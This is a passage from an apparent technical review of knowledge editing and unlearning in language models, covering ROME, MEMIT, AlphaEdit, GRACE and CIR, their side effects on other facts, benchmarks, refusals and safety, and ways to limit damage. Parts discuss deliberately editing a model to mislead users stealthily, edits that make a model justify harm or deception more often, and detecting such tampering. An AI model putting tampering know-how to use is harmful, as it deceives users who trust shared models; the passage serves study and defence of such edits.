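| Unedited model | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.45 / 0.75 / 0.36 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.37 / 0.81 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's weights | 0.92 / 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.95 / 0.81 |

After successive MEMIT edits, none of the programs compiled. With PMET, a related method, CodeQwen kept repeating "def". Python can read such a string as a valid name, so these programs compiled but did nothing useful.

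The code experiments are harder in several ways. Each edit has to produce a whole program, whereas a factual edit usually has to produce only a name. Functions such as "max" and "tuple" also appear throughout Python code, so an edit to one of them is likely to affect many other programs. A single wrong token can make a program fail, while a test that compares two possible answers can miss considerable damage. In two of the three models, a single MEMIT edit had already done serious harm, so the later collapse doesn't measure only the effect of accumulated edits.

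MEMIT's side effects also depend on whether it stores facts together or one after another. A joint calculation takes all the new keys into account, but successive calculations don't automatically protect earlier edits. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, stored 1,000 facts at once and found little change in perplexity, which rose from 17.80 to 17.90 in GPT-2 XL, from 9.46 to 10.78 in Llama-3.2 3B and from 7.43 to 7.66 in Qwen2.5 7B.

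MEMIT may also seem stable partly because its edits are weaker, and an edit that hardly takes effect is unlikely to do much damage. In Singh's separate tests on GPT-J with 2,000 facts, MEMIT produced the requested answer for 45.8% of them and ROME for 98.8%.

ROME's results vary too. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that about 99% of edits still worked after 100 successive ROME edits. Success on rephrased prompts fell to 70% or 80% by the tenth edit, depending on the variant, but was 84% or 89.5% at the end. Diffusion language models fill in text over several passes and usually let each token attend to later ones, so their first token isn't necessarily isolated. That could remove the condition that triggers sudden collapse, although the study didn't test this.

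The inconsistency in ROME's code could also explain some failures in ordinary models, because one bad edit in a sequence is enough to ruin everything after it. But it probably doesn't explain why two different models failed within 25 edits, since such bad edits make up well under 1% of CounterFact.

### Undoing an edit with a shared mask

If different edits use the same weights, one correction might reverse many of them. Holmov and colleagues trained a mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits. The mask is a fixed pattern that sets some weights in the edited matrix to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights and kept predictions close to the unedited model's. They then tried the mask on 1,700 new edits.

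| Model | Weights removed from the edited matrix | New edits reversed | Original perplexity | Perplexity after ROME | Perplexity with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |

In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed about 70% of the increase in perplexity. It also greatly reduced perplexity in collapse cases where ROME had pushed it above one million. In Llama-3.2, where ROME had done little damage, the mask slightly increased perplexity.

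The average of 44.51 in GPT-2 XL probably reflects a minority of very harmful edits. Yang and colleagues tested 1,000 normal edits on other text, and the worst raised perplexity only from 68.77 to 74.32.

The mask seems to work by weakening the signal that the edit adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributes 0.13 to the score of the original answer before an edit. Afterward, it contributes 4.55 to the score of the new one, about 35 times as much. Attention heads in later layers then add much more support for the new answer, while the later MLP blocks change little. The mask largely removes both the large initial signal and the extra support from attention heads, and the original answer usually returns. This is further evidence that ROME's edits outweigh old facts without erasing them.

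When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while making new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits depend on these weights, but more than a third still worked without them. The shared weights don't appear to be general-purpose in the sense of being essential for ordinary text, since perplexity in Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 stayed close to its original value after the mask removed them.

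## Side effects on other facts, general abilities and safety behaviour

Most edits leave the model fluent, so any damage appears only in its answers to particular questions and is harder to notice than a collapse. The edited model may state the new fact correctly but make mistakes about other people or fail at programming problems it used to solve. The amount of damage researchers find depends heavily on the questions they ask.

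### What the usual test checks

*Locality*, also called *specificity*, means that an edit leaves everything else alone. Meng and colleagues measure it with CounterFact's questions about neighbouring facts. One edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the test then asks for the native language of Montesquieu, which is still French. The neighbourhood score is the share of such prompts for which

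$$P^*(o^c) > P^*(o^*)$$

Here $P^*$ is the edited model's probability, $o^c$ is the correct answer ("French") and $o^*$ is the answer that the edit introduced ("English").

This test can miss several kinds of damage. It compares only two answers, so a model that now ranks "German" first still passes if it ranks "French" above "English". The prompts also never mention Darrieux, although the edit acts most strongly at that name. Meng and colleagues' overall score has the same gaps, because it combines the neighbourhood score with the success rates on the original prompt and on paraphrases.

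### Mentioning the edited fact first

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) changed the test by putting the edited statement before each neighbouring prompt. One prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The paper compared ROME and MEMIT with FT-L, which fine-tunes one layer and limits how much each weight can change.

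| Model | Method | Neighbourhood score, usual test | Neighbourhood score, edited statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| | FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| | FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The unedited models also do worse on the new test, because the added sentence itself makes "English" more likely. Compared with unedited GPT-J, the model edited with ROME scores 4 points lower on the usual test and 30 points lower on the new one. With MEMIT, the drops are 1 and 23 points. FT-L has a smaller drop on the new test, 9 points, and a drop of 4 on the usual one, but its edits carry over less well to paraphrases.

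The damage isn't limited to the two answers that the score compares. After a ROME edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, GPT-2 Medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the text had mentioned the Louvre. Words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", also became more likely. To capture such changes, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unedited model's predictions $P$ and the edited model's predictions $P^*$ over the whole vocabulary:

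$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In GPT-J, adding the edited statement to the prompt made the divergence about 5 times as large for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for FT-L. Both models receive the same prompt, so the added statement alone can't explain the increase.

This is likely because mentioning Darrieux triggers the full push towards the new answer, which attention can then carry to later tokens even if Montesquieu's key is nothing like Darrieux's. These failures therefore probably come from the strength of the push, and they are weak evidence that the edit damaged a general-purpose component. They still matter in practice, because an article or conversation about the Louvre will usually name it before turning to something else.

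### Related facts and unrelated abilities

An edit can harm related facts and unrelated abilities for different reasons. If an edit to a fact about one French speaker causes a wrong answer about Montesquieu, the reason may be only that the model represents the two people in similar ways. If the same edit made the model worse at arithmetic, damage to general-purpose components would be a more likely explanation than shared content. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction in its review of earlier work, citing Cohen and colleagues for inconsistent changes to related facts and Gu and colleagues for losses in summarization and sentiment analysis.

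In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured unrelated abilities after successive CounterFact edits. The table gives accuracy on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA).

| Model | ROME edits | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 59.2% |
| | 1 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 59.3% |
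| | 10 | 45.7% | 14.5% | 58.6% |
| | 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 56.3% |
| | 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 62.3% | 40.0% | 69.5% |
| | 10 | 62.3% | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| | 20 | 61.5% | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| | 50 | 38.6% | 16.7% | 41.9% |

Up to ten edits barely lowered these models' scores. After 50, Llama-2-7B scored close to chance on both multiple-choice tests. MEMIT did less damage, and 50 MEMIT edits left MMLU accuracy at 45.7% in Llama-2-7B and 62.1% in Mistral-7B. But in Pythia-12B, just ten ROME edits cut MMLU accuracy from 26.2% to 2.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had mostly stopped producing usable answers.

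Li and colleagues conclude that editing affects different abilities to roughly the same extent. Damage to general-purpose components would produce this pattern, but so would many small disturbances to separate parts. They didn't compare edits in different layers, which would be a first step towards telling these explanations apart.

### Medical questions

Benchmark averages can hide changes in individual answers. If an edit turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing only off-topic questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. They corrected single medical facts in layers 4 to 8 of three instruction-tuned models, a range that starts in the early layers and extends just past them. The table shows the share of off-topic questions from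 MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset, that the edited models still answered correctly.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.6% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| MEMIT | 64.8% | 48.5% | 57.0% |
| GRACE | 80.7% | 93.0% | 69.0% |

GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, yet models edited with it still lose between 7% and 31% of the answers they originally got right. Part of the loss must therefore have a cause other than changed weights. GRACE may apply a stored edit to the wrong question. The selected questions may also include some that the model first answered correctly by luck and wouldn't answer correctly again. With GRACE as a rough baseline, ROME's additional loss is 19 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 37 in Llama-3.2-3B and 13 in Qwen2.5-7B.

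This damage occurred even though the edits often failed. After editing with ROME, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer to only 32.7% of the questions the edits were meant to correct.

### Programs that run but give wrong results

For programming problems that didn't involve an edited Python function, Chhetri and colleagues also worked out how much of the loss after a single edit came from programs that didn't compile and how much from programs that compiled but failed their tests. Let $C$ be the share of problems with at least one program that compiles, and let $Q$ be the share of those that the model also solves. The share solved is then $P = CQ$. With subscript 0 for the original model and 1 for the edited one, the change in $P$ splits into two parts:

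$$\phi_C = (C_1 - C_0)\,\frac{Q_0 + Q_1}{2}, \qquad \phi_Q = (Q_1 - Q_0)\,\frac{C_0 + C_1}{2}$$

CodeLlama-7B starts with $C_0 = Q_0 = 1$. After a ROME edit, $C_1$ is 0.87 and the share solved is 0.45, so $Q_1$ is about 0.52. This gives $\phi_C \approx -0.10$ and $\phi_Q \approx -0.45$. More than four fifths of the loss therefore came from valid Python code that did the wrong thing.

On average across the three code models, failures to compile accounted for about 30% of the loss with ROME and 40% with MEMIT. Checking only whether the edited model still wrote valid code would therefore have missed most of the damage. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, also did somewhat worse on these problems, so weight changes probably don't explain all of ROME's loss here either.

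### Drift in what the model writes about

Fixed benchmarks can find only the problems their designers thought to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, searched for differences without choosing them in advance. They gave an original and an edited model the same prompts, showed 20 pairs of responses to another language model, and asked it to describe how the two sets differed. A different language model then used that description to judge whether the original or the edited model wrote each of a new set of responses. The description counted as valid only if these judgments beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

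The edited model was the base version of Llama3-8B after ten successive ROME edits. One edit set Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Average number validated | Average AUC of validated descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and opinion statements | 135 | 41 | 0.63 |
| Beginnings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37 | 0.71 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 0.71 |

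The AUC is the probability that the judge correctly ranks a pair of responses, one from each model, so 0.5 is chance. The differences were moderate but widespread. The edited model often drifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it tended to describe entertainers as political figures. It also justified harm or deception more often. But the usual yes-or-no scores for the personality statements barely changed.

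The drift towards Albania is the more convincing result, because it matches the content of an edit. The change in ethical attitudes is less certain, because it comes from a summary of many validated descriptions, and Pope and colleagues didn't test the summary's themes separately. They also didn't run a control that changed the same weights by a similar amount without inserting a fact, so it is unclear whether the content of the edits or the disturbance to the weights caused the change.

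### When developers remove knowledge

*Unlearning* is another targeted change, in which a developer trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private or dangerous information. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how the damage spreads to other knowledge. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 sets of 50 passages for the model to forget. After each unlearning run, they tested the model on the forgotten passages, other passages on the same topic, and the remaining topics.

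The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text less well. The perplexity and accuracy figures come from separate evaluations.

| Text | Perplexity, compared with the original model | Accuracy on questions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 5.20 times | 61.4% → 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | 57.9% → 54.3% |
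| Other topics | 2.42 times | 59.0% → 56.2% |

The order was the same in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and with two gentler methods, which raised perplexity on the forgotten text by at most 65%. Similarity between the forgotten text and the test text was also among the best predictors of damage. For gradient ascent in Llama, a statistical model using such features explained up to 82% of the variation in damage in tests that held out one topic at a time, and up to 71% on a separate topic kept for the final test.

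A simplified mathematical case shows why similarity matters. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed gradient ascent in linear regression. They compared the result with a model retrained without the forgotten example, whose features are the vector $x_f$. For another example with features $x_q$, the expected extra error is approximately

$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

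where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ doesn't depend on $x_q$. Doubling the overlap quadruples the extra error. ROME's side effects also depend on the overlap between two vectors, although the formula is different. The researchers found a similar pattern in image classifiers. When they removed the digit 9 from a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the digits it represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy.

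Damage fell with distance, which suggests that related content shares representations. If unlearning had mainly damaged components that all text needs, distance should matter much less. But the damage to other topics in Llama was also substantial. On a logarithmic scale, their perplexity rose about half as much as that of the forgotten passages, and their accuracy fell almost as much as that of passages on the same topic as the forgotten ones (2.9 points compared with 3.6). Unlearning may therefore damage both shared representations and general-purpose components, at least with gradient ascent. Su and colleagues didn't examine which layers were responsible.

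Pope and colleagues found milder effects in a version of Llama2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter. None of their 135 descriptions passed the test on personality statements, and about 10 of 50 passed on Wikipedia sentences, with an average AUC of only 0.59. On the Wikipedia sentences, the model more often left blanks or assigned people the wrong roles. This fits the pattern of side effects weakening with distance from the removed material, since sentences about named people resemble that material more than personality statements do.

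### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, so an obvious test is to count refusals before and after ordinary factual corrections. None of the studies above did this. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it can classify statements as hateful or harmless. A model could do well on both and still comply with a dangerous request.

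Even dozens of edits can compromise safety, according to one study, but the reported losses were small at first. In Llama-2-7B-chat, TruthfulQA accuracy was 30.2% before editing, 29.1% after 20 ROME edits and 25.0% after 50. The drop after 20 edits is about nine of the 817 questions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 38.7% after 20 edits and 26.4% after 50. By 50 edits, ROME had also badly damaged general abilities in the base versions of both models, so the later losses may have little to do with safety in particular.

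The ToxiGen results are even harder to interpret. Several heavily edited models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models always answered "hateful" and others always answered "harmless". Some scores therefore rose as the models broke down. Li and colleagues also attribute the higher scores after 100 edits to severe disruption of the model.

*Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024) reports that a single correct edit can affect a model's safety guardrails. However, this appears to be a study that others describe as inserting an unethical response, so it provides little evidence about well-meant corrections. Ordinary factual edits caused the ethical drift in Llama3-8B, but base models haven't had the training that teaches chat models to refuse.

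### The case that editing is a serious risk

In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have largely overlooked the dangers of editing. They worry that someone could deliberately edit a model to mislead or harm its users. Editing takes little compute or expertise and can leave the rest of the model apparently intact. Platforms that share models don't verify what an uploaded version has changed, and few users or institutions know about the risk. They call for models that resist tampering, better ways to detect and reverse edits, and checks on shared models.

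This argument doesn't depend on edits causing accidental damage, and it partly assumes that they cause little. Youssef and colleagues describe editing as stealthy because it has few side effects, and they say that minor changes to the methods can fix the known harm to general abilities. The failures that appear when a prompt mentions the edited subject weaken the claim that side effects are few, but they don't necessarily make edits easier to notice, because the usual locality test misses most of these failures.

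Side effects could also help to expose an edit. Pope and colleagues detected differences after ten edits. The language models that wrote and checked the descriptions cost about 10 cents per description, so testing all 200 would cost about $20, plus the computing needed to generate the responses. But the method requires a copy of the original model, and someone who downloads an altered version may not know which original to compare it with.

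### Is there a link to early components?

None of these studies links a loss of safety to general-purpose components in early layers, so the connection is still an inference. It is plausible because the components that produce a refusal take their input from the residual stream, which early layers help to build. But an edit could also weaken refusals by changing later components, or by adding content that makes a harmful answer more likely.

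*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) compares the share of harmful answers after edits to different layers of Llama-2-7B. This comparison can show where edits are most harmful but not why, because each layer contains many components and the same method may produce a stronger edit at one depth than at another. To test whether editing a general-purpose component causes the harm, researchers would have to identify such a component by ablation, make harmless factual edits there and in a matched component elsewhere, check that the changes to the residual stream were of similar size, and count refusals in both edited models. If refusals fell more after the edit to the general-purpose component, researchers would still need to test unrelated abilities to find out whether the edit had weakened safety in particular or made the whole model worse.

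## Ways to limit the damage, and how well they work

ROME and MEMIT partly protect the model's behaviour on ordinary text, because their formulas limit changes along directions the model uses heavily when processing such text. Newer methods make this protection stricter, use a different measure of what to preserve, or store edits outside the original weights. Most of the favourable results come from the methods' own designers, so tests by other groups deserve more weight.

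### Restricting edits to unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, modified MEMIT so that an edit should have no effect at all on a large set of stored facts. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and let $\Delta$ be a planned change to the down-projection $W$. AlphaEdit multiplies $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ that removes the directions those keys use:

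$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In theory, the layer's output for every protected key stays exactly the same, however large the change is.

To construct $P$, AlphaEdit splits $K_0K_0^\top$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the protected keys lies along it. It removes the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01 and keeps the rest. It also penalizes large changes and those that alter the outputs for earlier edits.

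For a single fact with key $k^*$ and no earlier edits, the change that another key $k$ receives simplifies to

$$r\;\frac{k^{*\top}Pk}{\lambda + k^{*\top}Pk^*}$$

where $r$ is the difference between the desired and current outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on size. MEMIT's fraction has the same form, with $C_0^{-1}$ in place of $P$. In the invented example with two coordinates, removing the common direction reduces the edited key (1, 1) to (0, 1). Keys on the common direction then receive nothing, but the key (0, 1) receives as much of the edit as the edited key does.

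If few unused directions remain, little of the edited key survives the projection, and the edit becomes weak. With $\lambda = 10$, for example, the edited key receives 90% of the intended change if the surviving part has a squared length of 90, 50% if it is 10, and only 9% if it is 1. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same weakness in edits whose keys lie largely along commonly used directions.

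Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B, with these results:

| Llama-3-8B | New answer beats the old one | Same, on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% |
| ROME | 64.40% | 61.42% | 49.44% |
| MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but its score on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 21 points. Either the protected facts didn't cover these neighbours, or the protection was incomplete.

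There is direct evidence that AlphaEdit's protection is incomplete. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the protected keys normally use every direction at least slightly, but AlphaEdit's cut-off treats weakly used directions as unused. They found that in Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's changes to the edited layer's outputs for protected keys grew over 2,000 edits and were often larger than MEMIT's.

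In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the default cut-off removes only a few dozen directions in a layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This leaves $P$ almost equal to the identity matrix, so projecting with it changes almost nothing. Switching the projection off barely changed edit success or scores on neighbouring facts in most settings. Changing the penalty on update size had a large effect, and performance collapsed when the penalty was very weak. A stricter cut-off preserved more neighbouring facts, but far fewer edits succeeded.

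AlphaEdit therefore seems to work mainly by keeping its changes small. Both groups propose rival methods, but others can easily repeat the test of switching off one term. AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits may also help. Liu and colleagues found that including the keys from earlier edits in the calculation reduced the total change to the weights. Replacing those keys with random ones, or strengthening MEMIT's general protection, also reduced the change but made edits less successful.

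### Independent tests of AlphaEdit

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often the new answer scored higher than the old one.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.20% | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.80% | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
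| GPT-2 XL | 22.10% | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% |
| GPT-J | 15.70% | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models scored about as well as guessing. GPT-J then recovered after 5,000 more, which is puzzling because further edits shouldn't repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

The number of edits a model tolerates also varies between studies, so no single number is safe. Xu and colleagues report that 90% of AlphaEdit's edits still worked after 4,000 successive edits in Llama-3-8B. But in the experiment with three random seeds, one AlphaEdit run had lost the ability to predict text after 1,000 edits.

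AlphaEdit also failed in two newer models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 45% of edits made the new answer score higher than the old one. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, so a change in the weights doesn't affect the stream in the simple way the formula assumes. In Phi-3-3.8B, AlphaEdit had almost no effect, but the unedited model already scored close to chance on this test, so the test may not suit the model.

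General abilities declined as edits accumulated. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU's exam questions fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Some edited models also wrote incoherent text while still scoring high on the usual editing tests. Suresh and Hariharan replaced the published code for generating text, which has a fault, but the incoherence persisted.

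Their study also measured refusals. XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score stayed stable for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. This is direct evidence that factual edits can disturb refusals, but the model was also losing its general abilities when the score fell. We also can't tell from a combined score whether the model complied with more dangerous requests or refused more harmless ones.

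Performance on a specialized subject can decline much earlier. Chen and colleagues made 100 successive medical edits with AlphaEdit and tested the models on the medical subjects in MMLU. Accuracy fell by 28.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, 9.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the two Llama models, accuracy on other subjects fell by about 3%. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics fell from 77.9% to 76.5% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, but to zero after 50 MEMIT edits.

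### Removing shared directions before computing the change

AlphaEdit takes its protected directions from a broad sample of facts. Another approach looks for directions shared by the texts used to make a change, on the assumption that these carry general information. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, developed it for removing knowledge.

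The weight update for training Llama-3.2-1B to forget that the capital of France is Paris had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. The researchers describe this as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly, but they didn't measure how much worse the model recalled Madrid. Updates for more distant facts, such as that salt contains sodium, had similarities of around 0.1 with the Paris update.

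A weight update is the product of the activations entering a matrix and the gradients at its output. CIR removes the most common directions from both before multiplying them. For an activation $a$, it first subtracts the part that lies along the average activation, which leaves $a'$, and then removes the 24 directions $p_i$ along which activations vary most:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

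It treats the gradients in the same way, with 36 directions. What remains should be more specific to the unwanted fact.

The method also leaves alone the special marker at the start of the text. Sondej and Yang reason that disturbing the model's representation there would affect all texts, which is consistent with the role of the first token's signal.

Researchers removed facts relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on different facts from the same field to see whether the knowledge returned. The drop in accuracy that remained after fine-tuning was about 80 times as large as with the best rival method for biology and 30 times as large for cyberattacks.

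The paper also reports that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less, but this is mostly because the researchers let the other methods raise the loss by 3% and limited CIR to 0.1%. Under the same 0.1% limit, none of the other methods reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, so CIR does remove more knowledge for the same small rise in loss. It is less clear whether CIR also preserves other abilities, because loss on Wikipedia text doesn't always reflect damage to reasoning or refusals.

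The choice of layers affected the results. In one comparison on the cyberattack questions, with the rise in loss limited to 0.5%, accuracy after the attempted recovery (lower is better) was 37.4% when the researchers targeted MLP blocks around layers 6 to 12 of 32, 47.4% for layers 0 to 6, and 48.2% for layers 18 to 24. The early layers were a poor target, but some later ones were no better.

CIR assumes that common directions are irrelevant to what the developer wants to remove. That assumption is reasonable for rare facts, but Sondej and Yang warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which could depend on directions that appear in many texts.

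### Using curvature to find what the model needs

*Loss curvature* measures how sharply a model's predictions get worse when its weights move in a given direction. This is a more direct measure of the direction's importance than how often ordinary text uses it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged curvature over about 20 million tokens. Directions that many texts share remain sharply curved in this average, while those used for memorization look almost flat because each memorized passage tends to depend on different ones.

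The researchers estimated curvature from two covariance matrices, one for the activations entering a weight matrix and one for the gradients at its output. If $\mu_j$ is the eigenvalue of an input direction and $\lambda_i$ that of an output direction, the curvature of the connection between them is approximately

$$\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

ROME's matrix $C$ contains only the input side. The output side adds information about how much the predictions depend on what the matrix writes.

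In OLMo-2 7B, they kept the most sharply curved connections, which accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the others from two of the three matrices in each MLP block in layers 23 to 25 of 32. The share of memorized training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84. The edited model's other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

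| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

On one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare types. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

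Directions that look unimportant on average can therefore carry arithmetic and rare facts, so methods that move edits onto such directions could damage both. One such method, CrispEdit, allows changes only where curvature is low, according to Yang, Fu and colleagues. However, Merullo and colleagues deleted many connections in late layers, and a small edit to a down-projection in an earlier layer could have quite different effects.

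FisherEdit uses a softer rule that allows a change to any weight but makes changes to sensitive weights more costly. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change to one weight and $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the loss for that weight, measured on 1,000 exam questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit raised the score on neighbouring facts from AlphaEdit's 73.25% to 75.68%, with almost equal success on the edits themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score on paraphrases rose from 64.15% to 71.08%. These are modest gains. The penalty also depends on the sample text, so weights that matter mainly for refusals could look unimportant on exam questions.

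### Editing only the components in a circuit

One way to try to limit side effects is to change only the components that produce an answer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called MCircKE. For each fact, the method uses EAP-IG to find the connections that matter for a question that depends on the fact indirectly, such as who is head of state in a certain football coach's country of citizenship. It then trains small corrections to the weight matrices in that circuit and keeps the rest of the model frozen.

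After edits with the method, GPT-2 Large (36 layers) correctly answered 50.4% of questions that required reasoning from an edited fact, compared with 15.0% after ROME edits. A separate test with 1,000 cases shows that the choice of circuit mattered. Training the identified circuit gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for training the same number of random connections and 39.3% for training every component.

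But the study doesn't show that editing a circuit causes less damage elsewhere. MMLU scores changed by 0.10% after MCircKE edits and 0.06% after ROME edits, while CommonsenseQA scores changed by 0.24% after MCircKE edits and 0.41% after ROME edits. Most of the tested models were GPT-2 models or GPT-J, which score close to chance on MMLU, so their scores had little room to fall. Zhao and colleagues also tested only single edits.

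Restricting an edit to a circuit may offer limited protection because the model still applies the edited matrices to every text. Circuits for different facts also overlapped far more than random sets of the same size, so many edits would change the same components. Editing only individual neurons might help, since neuron circuits are more specific to a task than circuits of whole components, but they also vary more from prompt to prompt.

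### Storing edits outside the original weights

GRACE stores each edit as a key and a value in a separate memory. At one layer, it compares the current activation with the stored keys. If a key is close enough, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's value. Otherwise the model runs as before. Unrelated text should be unaffected as long as its activations don't come close to a stored key.

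The same narrow matching makes it hard for an edit to carry over to new cases. Chen and colleagues asked models to apply a corrected medical fact to a new clinical case. With GRACE, Llama-3.2-3B kept 93.0% of its originally correct answers to off-topic questions, but answered only 7.0% of the new cases correctly. With AlphaEdit, it kept 77.5% and answered 27.8% of the new cases correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were much closer on new cases, at 29.2% for GRACE and 31.2% for AlphaEdit.

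WISE, which adds a trainable side memory and a mechanism that decides when to use it, faces a similar trade-off. In Yang, Fu and colleagues' tests of successive edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 43.6% of cases with WISE, 21.8% with GRACE and 99.8% with AlphaEdit. GRACE scored best on preserving neighbouring facts, at 78.1%, but an editor that rarely changes the target answer will also leave most other answers unchanged.

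Editing one row of a lookup table such as Engram's could limit side effects, because the change would reach only texts that contain a token sequence assigned to that row. It would protect most text much more reliably than a change to a down-projection. But the row for a landmark's name probably contributes to many facts about it, not just its location, and the rest of the model could still produce the old answer. The experiments that set whole tables to zero don't show whether a developer could replace one fact by changing a few rows.

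### Checking an edit before using it

All of these experiments edited open-weight models for research, and their results vary by model, layer and number of edits. A developer who plans to deploy an edited model therefore needs to test that particular model. The steps below start with quick checks of the planned change, followed by slower tests of the edited model.

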